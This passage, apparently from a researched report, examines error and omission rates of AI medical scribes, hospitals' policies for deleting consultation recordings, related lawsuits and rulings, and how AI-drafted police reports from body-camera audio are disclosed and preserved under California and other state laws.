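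*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the scribe company Tortus AI, tested only the drafting stage. The researchers gave GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, 25 transcripts of mock consultations under each of 18 set-ups, which produced 450 notes. Fifty doctors reviewed the notes, with two checking each note sentence for support in the transcript and each transcript sentence for relevant content missing from the note. They found unsupported content in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%).

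These percentages are much lower than the census's 31.3%, but they are shares of sentences, not notes. The notes averaged about 29 sentences, so the 191 unsupported sentences could affect as many as 42% of the 450 notes, or far fewer if they cluster. The share of errors that are omissions also depends on which errors are counted. Omissions make up 90% of all the errors the doctors marked, but 77% of the major ones, which could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, because the doctors rated 44% of the unsupported sentences as major and only 17% of the omissions.

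The census's strict panel explains part of the gap. It upheld 24.6% of the candidate errors from the search for invented content, but only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. A reviewer can check the transcript to see whether a fact was invented, but can nearly always defend leaving something out. If the panel had upheld omissions as often as inventions, omissions would have been the largest class of error in the census.

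The panel also didn't count a fact as missing if it appeared anywhere in the note. When an AI auditor reread 40 of the rejected omissions, it attributed 10 to this rule. Suppose a draft mentions a penicillin allergy in the plan but leaves the allergy heading empty. A reviewer who checks each heading separately would record an omission, but the census would not. A colleague who reads only the allergy heading before prescribing would miss the allergy.

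Still, the review standard can't explain the whole difference. Fox and colleagues argue that differences in method alone could produce a spread as wide as the one between published studies. But in their experiment, the omission share stayed between 22% and 34% under all four standards, compared with the 54% to 83% that Biro and colleagues found. Only 31% of the candidates were omissions before any review, so the search probably determined much of the result. Residents who have just read a script aloud may notice missing details that an AI search misses. The product also matters, since the same residents' method gave omission shares 29 percentage points apart for two scribes.

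The census's companion paper on omissions, also by Fox and colleagues, can't settle the question because the researchers planted its 500 errors themselves. The 298 omissions among them result from the study's design, so they don't show how often scribes leave things out.

Without written grading rules, a count of "important omissions" mostly reflects what the grader thinks belongs in a note. In the paper, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies between the doctors' own notes from the British consultations and the transcripts. The researchers asked two AI models to grade the importance of the same details, and the models' grades agreed barely more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.66 with written grading rules, though for a different pair of models and a larger set of details.

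Studies agree better when they count the same thing, such as omissions. These affected 15.4% of notes in the census. In live use at a Californian health system, physicians reported omissions in 18% of the 356 drafts they rated for Taylor and colleagues. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because the physicians relied on memory, whereas the panel had transcripts.

### What staged consultations leave unknown

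Apart from the ratings by Taylor and colleagues, every count above required a transcript or a script. Researchers could guarantee one by staging the consultation or using a published collection. Hospitals often can't guarantee a transcript, because many suppliers delete the audio within days or weeks. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, notes that few independent studies of accuracy exist, and that some tools may not store the recordings and transcripts a health provider would need to assess them itself. The Melbourne emergency department study showed that real visits can be checked when transcripts are kept.

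The census therefore can't give the error rate for notes in ordinary use. Its results varied widely with the source of the consultations, so a different mix would have changed the overall rate. At least one verified failure appeared in 43.4% of notes from the British recordings, 28.3% from the American ones, 18.3% from the scripts with planted details and 13.5% from the other scripts. The collections also differ in length, subject and sound quality, so these figures don't establish that natural speech causes more errors than scripts, or that error rates in real clinics must be higher still. Interruptions, relatives, interpreters and a wider range of accents could make real consultations harder to record accurately, but a connected scribe has the patient's name, and doctors may learn to speak more clearly for the software.

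The census also does not show how current products perform. The notes date from June and August 2026 and come from unidentified product versions, so nobody can tell from them whether a supplier has since fixed the telephone error or introduced a new one.

Saved conversations would allow both checks, because anyone can run them through the next version. Asgari and colleagues improved their prompts this way. Over one series of changes, major omissions across the same 25 transcripts fell from 61 to none. Another change, which made the model list the facts before writing the note, produced 25 major unsupported sentences, compared with 4 from a similar set-up. Without fixed transcripts to compare on, the company might have released that change, which sounded sensible.

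Live studies have mostly measured things other than errors. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, a randomised trial by Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to neither. The physicians assigned to a scribe had 48,349 visits, according to Fox and colleagues, but the information on errors came from surveys rather than an audit of the notes. Surveys can reveal mistakes that physicians noticed but can't count the ones they missed. Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, found errors in drug names and diagnoses in NHS use, which proves that such mistakes happen but gives no rate.

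It is also unclear whether AI scribes make notes worse. The census had no doctors' notes for comparison. HealthDay (2026) reports on a study for the US Veterans Health Administration in which 30 raters compared notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 people on five standard cases. The AI notes scored lower, but these cases were also staged, and a quality score doesn't show how many facts were wrong. Doctors writing notes in the evening after a full clinic may do worse than the people in the study.

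The largest gap in this evidence is that all these studies examined drafts rather than signed notes. Errors in a draft are harmless if the doctor corrects them all before signing. Biro and colleagues expect omissions to be the hardest errors to catch, because the doctor has to spot them from memory. A later experiment with AI-drafted messages to patients, cited by Fox and colleagues, found less of a difference between omissions and wrong facts. Physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors of either kind. If doctors check notes about as well as those physicians checked messages, most errors in drafts remain in the signed notes.

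Editing records alone don't show whether the drafts were accurate or whether physicians corrected the errors in them. Taylor and colleagues had the supplier's figures for 960 notes, 14.9% of which physicians had signed without changing a word. Physicians who rated their own drafts found an error with a risk of serious harm in 5.3% of them, so some unedited notes may well contain one. Average editing ranged from 1.9% of the words for one physician to 69.3% for another. The first may have had excellent drafts or may not have read them, and the second may have corrected errors or preferred a different style. To find out, an auditor would need the conversation, the draft and the signed note from the same visits.

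## Medical scribes: why recordings are deleted and who may have them

Anyone who wants to collect all three has to do so quickly, because hospitals and suppliers delete the recorded conversation long before the note. No common rule sets how long they keep it. Misrai and colleagues cite research that found no shared standard among suppliers for handling audio, transcripts or notes.

### How long recordings last

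Microsoft's limit is among the longest. It keeps the audio and transcripts from its scribe for up to 90 days, according to *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot*. It keeps doctors' dictation for 180 days so that the software can adapt to each voice, but dictation records only the doctor, so it can't show what a patient said.

American hospitals mostly promise shorter retention periods. UCSF Health tells patients that it permanently deletes recordings within 30 days. The medical group CPCMG deletes audio and transcripts after 30 days, and explains that the delay leaves time for quality checks. UCLA Health keeps both for 14 days, according to its AI chief in the Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* Penn Medicine's *Ambient documentation (AI scribe) frequently asked questions (FAQs)* gives the period only as "a short time".

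UC Davis Health has published two different figures for how long its scribe's recordings are kept. In an article about the scribe, UC Davis Health (2025) quoted Leiserowitz, who helped vet the suppliers, as saying that recordings disappear within 10 days. The health system's page for patients, *Clinical Note-Taking Technology*, gives the period as 30 days. The policy may have changed, but a patient who relied on the longer figure and asked for a recording on day 20 might find that it had already been deleted.

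According to Business Insider's *Cleveland Clinic Doctors Are Embracing Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), the Cleveland Clinic keeps recordings for about 30 days, after which they are "de-identified and unretrievable". It is unclear from this wording whether the audio is destroyed or kept with names removed.

Nabla, a scribe company founded in France, goes furthest in deleting recordings. *All you need to know about Nabla's privacy and security features* (Baudelaire, 2023), as updated in April 2024, explained that the software transcribed audio in small chunks and discarded each one, so the full recording never existed on Nabla's systems. This is consistent with a 2024 press report that Nabla erased the original audio. Transcripts and notes were kept for 14 days by default, and backups for another seven. Nabla still stores no audio by default and keeps notes for 14 days, though customers can change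 that period. Under Nabla's *Storage Policy*, the period starts when the doctor opens a new encounter, and Nabla sends a reminder three days before deletion. A doctor who has the transcript but no audio can trace the language model's mistakes, but not those made by the speech recognition.

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows deletion of the recording and transcript as soon as a clinician has signed off the summary. Suppose the patient on prednisolone sees her doctor on 1 March, reads the note at home, and queries the dose on 20 March. Where she was treated determines whether anyone can still check the note against the recording.

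| Organisation or product | Stated period for audio | Is there a recording on 20 March? |
|---|---|---|
| Nabla | Not stored by default | No |
| NHS England guidance | May go once the clinician signs | Probably not |
| UCLA Health | 14 days (press report) | No |
| UC Davis Health | 10 or 30 days | Only if 30 is right |
| UCSF Health | Within 30 days | Possibly |
| CPCMG | 30 days | Yes |
| Cleveland Clinic | About 30 days (press report) | Yes |
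| Microsoft Dragon Copilot | Up to 90 days | Probably |

### Reasons to delete

Patients tell doctors things they would not want anyone else to hear. *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences* (Gerke and Simon, 2025) discusses an invented patient who plans to ask whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing some new symptoms. The patient refuses the scribe at first, agrees when the doctor explains that she now relies on it, and then never asks the question. Even if the scribe captured the visit perfectly, the note would lack the most important fact, the patient's drug use.

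A credible promise to delete recordings might help some patients like this one. Boose, of the Cleveland Clinic, told Business Insider that patients are mainly concerned about what happens to the recordings. The promise would not help patients who don't want to be recorded at all.

Another reason to delete recordings is that they could be stolen. Physicians Practice (2026) notes that the supplier holds all the audio, interim transcripts, drafts and visit data that a scribe generates. A hospital group that records 1,000 visits a day would have about 30,000 recordings in storage if it kept each one for 30 days, and 365,000 if it kept each one for a year. If it deleted most recordings at 30 days but kept a random one in a hundred for a year, it would add only about 3,350 to the 30,000. The risk of theft is therefore a strong reason not to keep everything, but a fairly weak reason not to keep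 a sample.

Removing names reduces the privacy risk but doesn't eliminate it. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, stops applying to a record once an organisation removes listed identifiers such as names, addresses and phone numbers. Gerke and Simon warn that outsiders can still identify the person fairly easily by matching the record with other data. A voice can also identify someone, so the hospital might have to disguise it, which could make the audio less useful for testing speech recognition. They also consider destroying the audio and keeping a de-identified transcript. If nobody has validated the transcript before the audio is destroyed, doctors can rely only on memory to find its errors.

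The recording is still useful after the doctor signs the note, though some argue it is no longer needed because she was in the room and is responsible for the note. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages missed most of the planted errors, and the hospital can't tell from a signature how often its scribe makes mistakes.

### Does deletion lower liability?

Goodman and Morgan argue in "Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?" (*New England Journal of Medicine*, December 2025) that fear of lawsuits may matter more than privacy in decisions to delete. According to a summary in *AI Medical Scribes*, a post from the prostate cancer support group IPCSG, they believe that most and perhaps all US institutions delete transcripts once the note is final. A transcript deleted then is available while the doctor edits the note, but is gone before a patient's lawyer would normally file a claim.

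Their evidence is informal and comes from conversations with colleagues and discussions in research and legal networks. Several of the published policies above allow recordings to be kept for days or weeks rather than deleted immediately. This makes little difference to a lawsuit, because American patients usually have at least a year to sue.

It is harder to show that deleting recordings lowers liability. Brady (2026) reports in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that the experts are concerned about errors in the notes. A mistake in a note can lead to a mistake in treatment, and the clinician is responsible for it whether or not AI wrote the note. Deleting the audio doesn't correct the note. Brady found no public malpractice case tied to a scribe, though Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, cautioned that this "doesn't mean there are zero". So there is no public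 verdict showing whether a missing recording helps the doctor or the patient.

It could plausibly do either. Suppose a patient bleeds after starting a new drug and sues because nobody warned her. The doctor did warn her, but the scribe left the warning out of the note and the doctor didn't notice. The recording would be an excellent defence. Without it, the doctor has only her own word against a note that seems to support the patient.

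Now suppose a patient mentioned chest pain, the doctor didn't follow up, and the note doesn't mention it. If the patient later has a heart attack, the recording could cause the doctor to lose the case, so deletion protects her. Whether deletion benefits a hospital overall depends on how often each situation leads to a claim and how much the claims cost, and nobody has published those numbers. Misrai and colleagues likewise think a transcript can help a clinician in litigation, but not in every dispute, and only if it is accurate.

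Goodman and Morgan add that patients increasingly record visits on their own phones. A patient may then produce a recording after the hospital has deleted its own, leaving the hospital with nothing to compare it to.

Deletion may also increase the number of injuries. A hospital that checks its recordings and finds that the scribe often confuses "fifteen" with "fifty" can warn its doctors. A hospital without recordings may learn of the problem only after several patients have taken the wrong dose. Each of those patients might find it harder to prove a case, but more patients would be injured. The lawyers' argument covers only claims made after an injury, so it omits the injuries that checking recordings could prevent.

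### The case for keeping transcripts

Goodman and Morgan want transcripts kept mainly because they are the obvious ground truth for evaluating a scribe. When they wrote, they noted a lack of peer-reviewed studies of real visits that measured how often the summaries contain errors and whether clinicians catch them. The Melbourne emergency department study has since shown how much a hospital can learn from saved transcripts, but it covers only one site.

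Their article, as IPCSG describes it, includes an invented consultation. A patient has a burning pain across one side of the back. It hurts to touch but does not get worse with movement, and ibuprofen hasn't helped. The AI note records only musculoskeletal back pain and a plan for physical therapy. It leaves out the details that could point to shingles without a rash, so someone who read only the note would see a common diagnosis and a sensible plan.

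They also see transcripts as useful for research. Studies could test whether doctors who interrupt patients more often make more diagnostic errors, or whether people with rare cancers mention subtle symptoms years before their diagnosis. The cancer study would require hospitals to keep transcripts for years and link them to named patients' later records. This is much more intrusive than keeping a sample for a few months to test a scribe, and a patient who agrees to the test could reasonably refuse to take part in the research.

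Another complaint is that suppliers may keep data that hospitals delete. Microsoft de-identifies or pseudonymises data and uses it to improve its models. According to Baudelaire, doctors could attach a transcript to the feedback they sent Nabla, which masked the identifying details and stored the transcript permanently. Practice varies, and UCSF Health tells patients that it doesn't use recordings for research or training. But if a supplier keeps de-identified conversations, it can use them to develop new products even though the hospital can no longer use them to check the product it already has.

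Some of the proposed remedies need no change in the law. Lawyers usually lead the committees that decide on retention, and Goodman and Morgan think these lawyers see the risks of transcripts more clearly than the benefits. Goodman and Morgan want clinicians and researchers to tell the committees that the tools have not gone through a rigorous regulatory evaluation. They also suggest anonymous surveys so that hospitals can learn what other hospitals do.

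Hospitals could then permanently de-identify transcripts so that nobody can link them to a patient or a clinician. A hospital could still estimate an error rate if it de-identified the draft and the signed note in the same way and kept all three together. But if a reviewer found that a draft had turned 15 mg into 50 mg, nobody could warn the patient, because nobody could tell whose draft it was. Masking identifying details can also hide errors. Nabla's method replaces a date of birth with a placeholder, so a reviewer can't tell whether the scribe recorded the right one.

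Misrai and colleagues prefer pseudonymised transcripts, in which a code replaces the patient's name and the hospital can keep the key separately. A reviewer who found the dosing error could then ask the keyholder to contact the patient. But a court might order the keyholder to identify the patients in other transcripts.

Goodman and Morgan suggest that existing law may already protect transcripts from discovery (the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant material) if a hospital uses them strictly for quality improvement. For transcripts that remain linked to patients and are open to wider research, they propose new statutes that could create a safe harbour for hospitals or a "blackout" period during which malpractice lawyers can't obtain the transcripts.

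An obvious drawback of the blackout is that an injured patient might know that the hospital has a transcript of her visit and be unable to use it in court. She would be no worse off than if the hospital had deleted it, and later patients might be safer. Still, many people would find it hard to accept that a hospital may study a conversation that the patient's lawyer can't see.

Clinicians may resist as well. Bhatia (2026), in *AI Scribe data policy*, describes a backlash that summer when a large health-records supplier began keeping de-identified transcripts by default. Bhatia works for Healthie, which competes with such suppliers and so has an interest in the story. Misrai and colleagues also worry that doctors who expect an audit might start speaking for the recording instead of the patient. They therefore want reviewers to come from outside line management, clinicians to be able to contest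 findings, and audits meant for learning to be kept separate from any disciplinary process. They present these safeguards as a proposal to test, and their pilot study has shown only that such audits look feasible.

### The Washington ruling

Gail Renee Raphael wanted a recording of a medical visit for reasons that had little to do with AI errors. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* reports that an AI scribe was in use when she met her primary care doctor for the last time, in March 2026. Henry's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* describes a telehealth visit with a physician at The Vancouver Clinic, in Washington State. They discussed the physician's failed attempts to find Raphael a rheumatologist, and at the end the physician said she was withdrawing as Raphael's doctor.

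Raphael asked the Clark County Superior Court for a preliminary injunction and for access to the recording, which the clinic's DAX scribe had made. The American Medical Association, a Washington doctors' association and a Washington hospital association filed a brief supporting the clinic's position. Henry calls the result a win for physicians in an article that is the American Medical Association's own account.

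Washington's health information law gives patients the right to see or copy their recorded healthcare information within 15 working days of a written request. A provider may refuse if it reasonably concludes that the information exists "solely" for one of a few internal or legal uses, such as peer review, quality assurance or lawsuits. The clinic relied on another of these uses, "administrative purposes".

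On 7 August the court agreed. It took the ordinary meaning of "administrative purpose" to be "for the internal operation or use of an institution". Physicians use the DAX recording to help prepare the written record of a visit. The court found that this is an administrative purpose, so the recording is exempt.

The definition is broad, since a clinic also uses a patient's finished chart internally. In their brief, the associations distinguish the recording from the chart because doctors base care on the final note, which reflects their professional judgment. The recording is a temporary tool for writing that note, like dictation or handwritten jottings. The comparison describes the doctor's use of the recording quite well but its contents less well, because dictation contains only what the doctor chose to say, while the recording also contains the patient's words. In Raphael's case, it also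 captured the doctor ending the relationship, which was not a draft of a note.

The word "solely" could matter in later cases. If a doctor replayed a recording to decide on a patient's treatment, the clinic would find it harder to argue that the recording's purpose was only administrative. But quality assurance is also on the list of exemptions, so a Washington clinic could probably keep recordings to check its scribe without having to give patients copies. That weakens one reason for deleting them quickly.

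One trial judge made this decision about one state's access law, and it doesn't bind other courts. Henry doesn't mention an appeal. In the reasoning that Henry reports, the judge does not decide whether a patient could obtain a recording through discovery in a malpractice case, or how long a clinic has to keep one. The associations argued that federal law also leaves recordings outside the medical record, but the quoted passages rely only on the state law.

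Patients who are not in a court case may also be refused recordings. UCSF Health does not give out copies because it considers recordings to be outside the "designated record set", the records that HIPAA entitles patients to see. It also generally forbids patients to record visits themselves, citing California's protections for staff privacy. A patient there who disagrees with a note can ask the care team to review it, but she has no recording to support her.

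### Access and deletion in England

NHS England advises that patients' right to copies of their data under UK data protection law covers the audio as well as the transcript, notes and summaries. An organisation that receives a request must pause deletion of that patient's data and respond within one month. A patient who disputes the accuracy of the data can also ask the organisation to restrict its use, and the organisation must then keep the data until it has considered the challenge.

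These rights are only useful while the recording exists. If the system automatically deletes the audio once the doctor signs the summary, a patient who reads a letter the following week is too late to get a copy. A Californian patient who can't have a copy, but whose recording is kept for 30 days, can at least ask the hospital to listen to it during that time.

The guidance allows organisations to keep material longer when they need it to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. It also says they should review how often the tool is correct, so a hospital would have good grounds to keep a sample. But it doesn't specify how long to keep the sample or how large it should be. In the guidance's suggested script, clinicians promise patients that the recording will be deleted once the clinician has checked the notes. A hospital that kept some recordings for monitoring would have to change that script,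 because the promise would no longer be true.

HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches* (2026) reported the guidance on 30 March. The next day, NHS England stopped updating the website that carries the guidance, so any later revision would appear elsewhere.

### Patients who never agreed to be recorded

Some patients object to the recording itself. *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint*, by the technology vendor Glacis, describes a suit that Jose Saucedo filed in San Diego in November 2025. Saucedo alleges that Sharp HealthCare recorded his appointment that July without his consent, and that he found out only when he read the AI-generated notes. Sharp allegedly apologised but told him it could not remove the audio from the supplier's servers, where it would stay for about 30 days.

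The HIPAA Journal's *Lawsuit Alleges AI Platform Illegally Recorded Patient-Clinician Conversations* reports on a federal lawsuit in California against Sutter Health and Memorial Healthcare Services. The lawsuit concerns a tool that records consultations and sends the audio outside the organisation for transcription.

Complying with HIPAA may not be enough to defeat such claims. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the plaintiffs rely on wiretapping and medical confidentiality statutes, which can impose their own consent requirements. Plaintiffs have already used the same statutes against hospitals over tracking software on their websites, and the prospect of statutory damages (sums set by law that don't require proof of loss) helped them obtain settlements. The firm also advises providers to consider whether spouses and carers in the room know about the recording.

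Deleting recordings promptly does not resolve these complaints, because the alleged wrong took place when the recording began. It can even hurt the person complaining. If Sharp had erased the audio as soon as Saucedo objected, it would have respected his wishes but destroyed the best evidence for his case.

Consent to a recording also doesn't cover every later use of it. Gerke and Simon describe *US v Hollern*, in which patients had signed forms that allowed a chiropractor to record them for medical purposes. He used the recordings to teach other chiropractors how to sell long courses of treatment, and was convicted under the federal wiretap law. Checking a scribe's accuracy is a far more respectable purpose and much closer to the patient's care, but a hospital that has told patients it uses recordings only to write their notes would need to tell them about this new use before it began.

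## Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Unlike hospitals, which delete the audio and keep the note, police departments that use AI to write reports usually keep the original recording. Body-camera footage is evidence, and a court may want to know who has held it. Until December 2025, however, departments often had no copy of the AI system's first draft.

That was a design choice in Draft One, a program from Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police.

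### From the camera to the signed report

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (version of 18 May 2026) describes the process. When an officer stops recording, the audio uploads to Axon Evidence, the company's online evidence store, and speech-recognition software transcribes it. Five minutes later she can request a draft. She selects the recordings, enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether she made an arrest, and chooses a length between about 200 and 800 words. The software suggests details that the transcript lacks, and she can type or dictate notes. A language model then turns the transcript and her notes into a narrative, by default in the first person.

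The officer edits this draft, which has bracketed prompts where the audio lacked a detail, such as a suspect's clothing. She can't submit the report until she has dealt with each prompt. She then types her name under a statement that she has reviewed the text and would testify to its accuracy. Finally, she sends the report to her supervisor or pastes it into the department's records system.

Axon's Draft One uses the audio but not the video. The ACLU (2024) points out that transcription and drafting can each introduce errors, as in a medical scribe. To improve the drafts, Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they see, repeat what people tell them and translate foreign speech. These additions also change the source record. If an officer says "he's reaching for something", her words go into the transcript whether or not the man reached for anything, so an auditor should treat them as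 her account and check them against the video.

As with the Melbourne doctors' additions, a sentence with no match in the audio may still be correct. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) quotes a Wyoming police chief who notes that a camera can't smell alcohol on a driver's breath, so the officer has to add that detail.

Departments can turn on safeguards to make officers read the drafts. One inserts absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, which officers must find and delete. Another requires officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words, though moving words counts as a change. Axon also blocks drafts for felonies and arrests unless the department allows them.

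Careful reading takes time, however. The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) reports that the sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, dropped Draft One after a trial. The office considered the planted errors essential, but they used up much of the time the software was meant to save. In nearby Heber City, the setting that plants errors was off, and the police chief hadn't known it existed.

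### Obvious errors and plausible ones

Heber City is better known for a report that said an officer had turned into a frog. According to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026), the camera had picked up dialogue from the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. According to the Park Record, however, Heber City's chief told the city council in October 2025 that he had heard the story from his son-in-law, an officer in West Jordan, and that he thought a *Harry Potter* film had been on. In either version, readers could tell that the report was wrong without checking the recording.

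Most errors are probably less obvious than this. SmarterArticles describes a May 2026 study by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues, in which 92 experienced police supervisors rated 80 reports, 20 of them written with Draft One. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, by enough to move a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. But they did no better than chance at guessing which reports involved AI, so a department can't rely on supervisors to pick out AI-written reports for extra checking.

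In Axon's own study, 24 experts rated Draft One reports as highly as officers' reports for comprehensiveness, neutrality and objectivity, and higher for terminology and coherence. The two results may be compatible, because a report can be coherent and still get facts wrong.

### The 2025 investigation

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published an investigation of Draft One. The group had obtained police reports, emails, purchasing documents, policies and software settings from dozens of agencies through public-records requests, and compared them with Axon's manuals and marketing.

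EFF found that Draft One saved neither the first draft nor any edited version, so the draft was lost once an officer had pasted the text into her report and closed the window. The logs recorded her request for a draft and her signed acknowledgement, but none of the text. If a report described a "threatening gesture", nobody could tell later whether the officer had written those words or the AI had inferred the gesture from the audio.

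Some departments couldn't list the reports that involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to search for them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure line in each report, so it could search for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025. When police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to find their AI-assisted reports, an Axon employee exported a list from the company's internal records. The current guide describes a usage report that covers every user in a department, so this problem should now be smaller.

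Axon had been open with police about discarding the drafts. At a recorded roundtable, its product manager explained that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. He also described having no extra copies in the cloud as an advantage. Another Axon director compared the draft to earlier versions of a report in a word processor, which nobody expects an officer to save. EFF replied that a word-processor draft has one author, while an officer using Axon's system edits text the system wrote.

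The comparison works reasonably well for the officer's later edits but badly for the first draft, which is the only version that shows what the AI wrote before she changed it. Drafts name victims and witnesses, so the concern about extra copies is legitimate, but the department is keeping the footage anyway, which reveals far more about those people.

Axon told the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre in a statement that Draft One's safeguards "make its use visible at every stage". The logs show who used the software and when, but they can't show which words came from it.

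Axon's *FAQ* (2025), published about two weeks before EFF's investigation, describes the company's own programme for studying the drafts, in which a language model compares each draft with the submitted report and summarises the officer's edits. Axon can keep the summaries for up to seven years, unless the department asks it to delete them sooner. They may help Axon improve the software, but they can't help a defendant, because the process removes identifying details and much of the wording. In Axon's example, the summary of one edit states only that the officer added evidence and chain of custody for a weapon. The summaries also can't reveal errors that officers didn't notice.

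### California's law

California's legislature responded with SB 524, which became Penal Code section 13663 and has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to software that drafts police reports from camera footage or an officer's dictation.

An AI-assisted report must name every AI program used and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign the report to verify that she has reviewed its contents and that the facts are true and correct. For as long as the department keeps the official report, it must also keep the first draft and an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which video and audio, if any, went into the report.

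The section also bars the supplier from selling or sharing the department's data, except for the department's own purposes or under a court order. The supplier may still access the data to fix faults, reduce bias or improve accuracy.

The statute defines the first draft as "the initial document or narrative produced solely by artificial intelligence". It does not require the department to keep the officer's edits, the transcript, the model's version number or the footage itself. The audit trail could therefore identify a recording that the department has since destroyed under another rule. The section also sets no penalty for violations.

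An earlier version of the California bill would have required preserving every draft and every change the officer made. Lawmakers later limited the duty to the first draft and dropped a requirement that the audit trail identify anyone who changed the report. A reader can compare the first draft with the signed report to see what changed, but can't tell whether the officer or her supervisor changed it.

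### Police objections

The California Police Chiefs Association and the Peace Officers Research Association of California, which represents rank-and-file officers, opposed the bill. *SB 524* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, quotes the officers' association at length.

Its main concern was that a disclosure on every page would make reports look unreliable, even if AI had only corrected the grammar, and that defence lawyers would exploit this. The objection has some force, because the required sentence is the same whether the AI wrote one paragraph or the whole report. An officer who has rewritten most of the AI's first draft could use that draft to show how much of the report is her own work. The final law also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement, which should make it harder for a lawyer to present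 her correction of an AI mistake as a change in her story.

The association also feared that the law would cover spell-checkers, which seems unlikely because the statute's definition is limited to systems that draft or enhance report narratives. Its objection to the cost of keeping every draft became much weaker when lawmakers chose to require only the first, which is a few hundred words of text stored alongside hours of video. Training and administration will still cost money, and the association also worried that departments might discipline officers for honest paperwork mistakes.

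The bill's sponsor, the California Public Defenders Association, also made a mistake when it told the committee that departments could meet every requirement by adjusting Draft One's settings. EFF had just found that the software did not keep first drafts at all. When the governor signed the bill, EFF wrote that either Axon would have to change the product, or departments would have to save the drafts themselves or stop using it.

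### Other states

Utah passed the first state law on AI-assisted police reports, SB 180, in 2025. Each report must carry a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they checked it for accuracy. The law doesn't require the department to keep the AI's draft. The certification identifies who is responsible for the report, but if the department discards the draft, anyone who later doubts a sentence can't find out where it came from.

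A follow-up bill, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), proposed that departments publish which safeguards their software offers and whether officers may turn them off. Disclosure has been a problem. Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025) discusses a *Mother Jones* investigation that found many departments trying Draft One did not disclose their use of AI. But the bill wouldn't preserve drafts either.

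At the end of 2025, EFF expected many more states to pass laws in 2026. California still appears to be the only state that requires police to keep the AI draft. On 2 February 2026, a Virginia House committee postponed until the next session a bill that would make police disclose their use of AI in reports, according to VPAP's legislative tracker page *HB1294* (2026). SmarterArticles reports that in August, when police in three Wyoming cities were testing AI tools, the state had no law requiring police to disclose AI use or keep drafts.

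Prosecutors can also act without a new law. In King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, the prosecuting attorney's office refuses any police narrative written with AI assistance.

### Axon's settings compared with the statute

In its guide, Axon announces a feature for keeping original drafts, due in December 2025, and describes it as support for new legislation. Whether a California police department complies depends on how it sets up the software.

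| Draft One in the May 2026 guide | What section 13663 requires | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft retention is off by default | Keep the first draft | Only if the department turns it on or saves drafts another way |
| Saves only the original, unedited draft | Keep the first draft | Yes, but unclear if the officer generated several |
| Does not save later edits | Nothing | Yes |
| Does not store the officer's typed or spoken additions | Nothing specific | Probably |
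| Can delete drafts along with the footage | Keep the draft as long as the report | Only if the footage lasts at least as long |
| Logs the user and the recordings | Identify both | Yes, if the log lasts as long as the report |
| Default acknowledgement names Draft One | Name the program and include the set sentence | Only if the department adds the sentence |

Axon says it leaves draft retention off by default so that departments don't start storing drafts before updating their policies. This is reasonable in states that don't require departments to keep drafts. But in California, which does, a department that overlooks the setting will break the law with its first AI-assisted report unless someone saves the draft manually.

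The system saves the draft the officer reviewed before inserting it into her report. But she can first ask for a shorter or longer draft, add details, or discard the draft and start again, and the guide doesn't make clear which version the system keeps if she does. The statute requires the initial draft to be kept. If the system keeps only the one she accepted, her earlier drafts are lost.

The expiry setting is easier to get wrong. Suppose a department keeps footage of minor incidents for two years and reports for seven. If it lets drafts expire with the footage, it will lose them five years too early. Axon tells such departments to leave the setting off, but the system then keeps the drafts indefinitely. It has no option to keep them for seven years. A department that wants to comply may therefore keep drafts about victims and witnesses long after it has destroyed the reports.

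Departments that also use Axon's records system can lose the original draft when a court seals part of a case. If staff redact the narrative, the system deletes the entire draft, even though the redacted report remains. A department that wants to keep the draft has to download it beforehand, as Axon advises.

Disclosure also depends partly on the officer. A department can add the required sentence as an automatic header or footer, but she can delete it. She can also copy up to half of a draft, in pieces of 250 characters, before the software prompts her to sign the acknowledgement. California's law still requires her to disclose the AI and sign the finished report. If she doesn't disclose it, the log will show that she requested a draft, but a defence lawyer who sees only the report won't know to ask for the log.

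### Tracing one phrase

Suppose a shop guard stops a man at the door with an unpaid jacket, and an officer arrives. Her camera records the man telling her, "I was going to pay for it," but her signed report reads, "He stated that he was not going to pay for it." The man's intention could decide the case, and the saved draft would show whether the AI or the officer added the "not".

His lawyer listens to the footage and finds the discrepancy. If the department has kept only the footage and the report, as was normal with Draft One before the new feature, she can show that the report is wrong but not why. The officer can blame the AI, and nobody can disprove that claim. EFF raised the same concern about officers whose testimony contradicts their reports.

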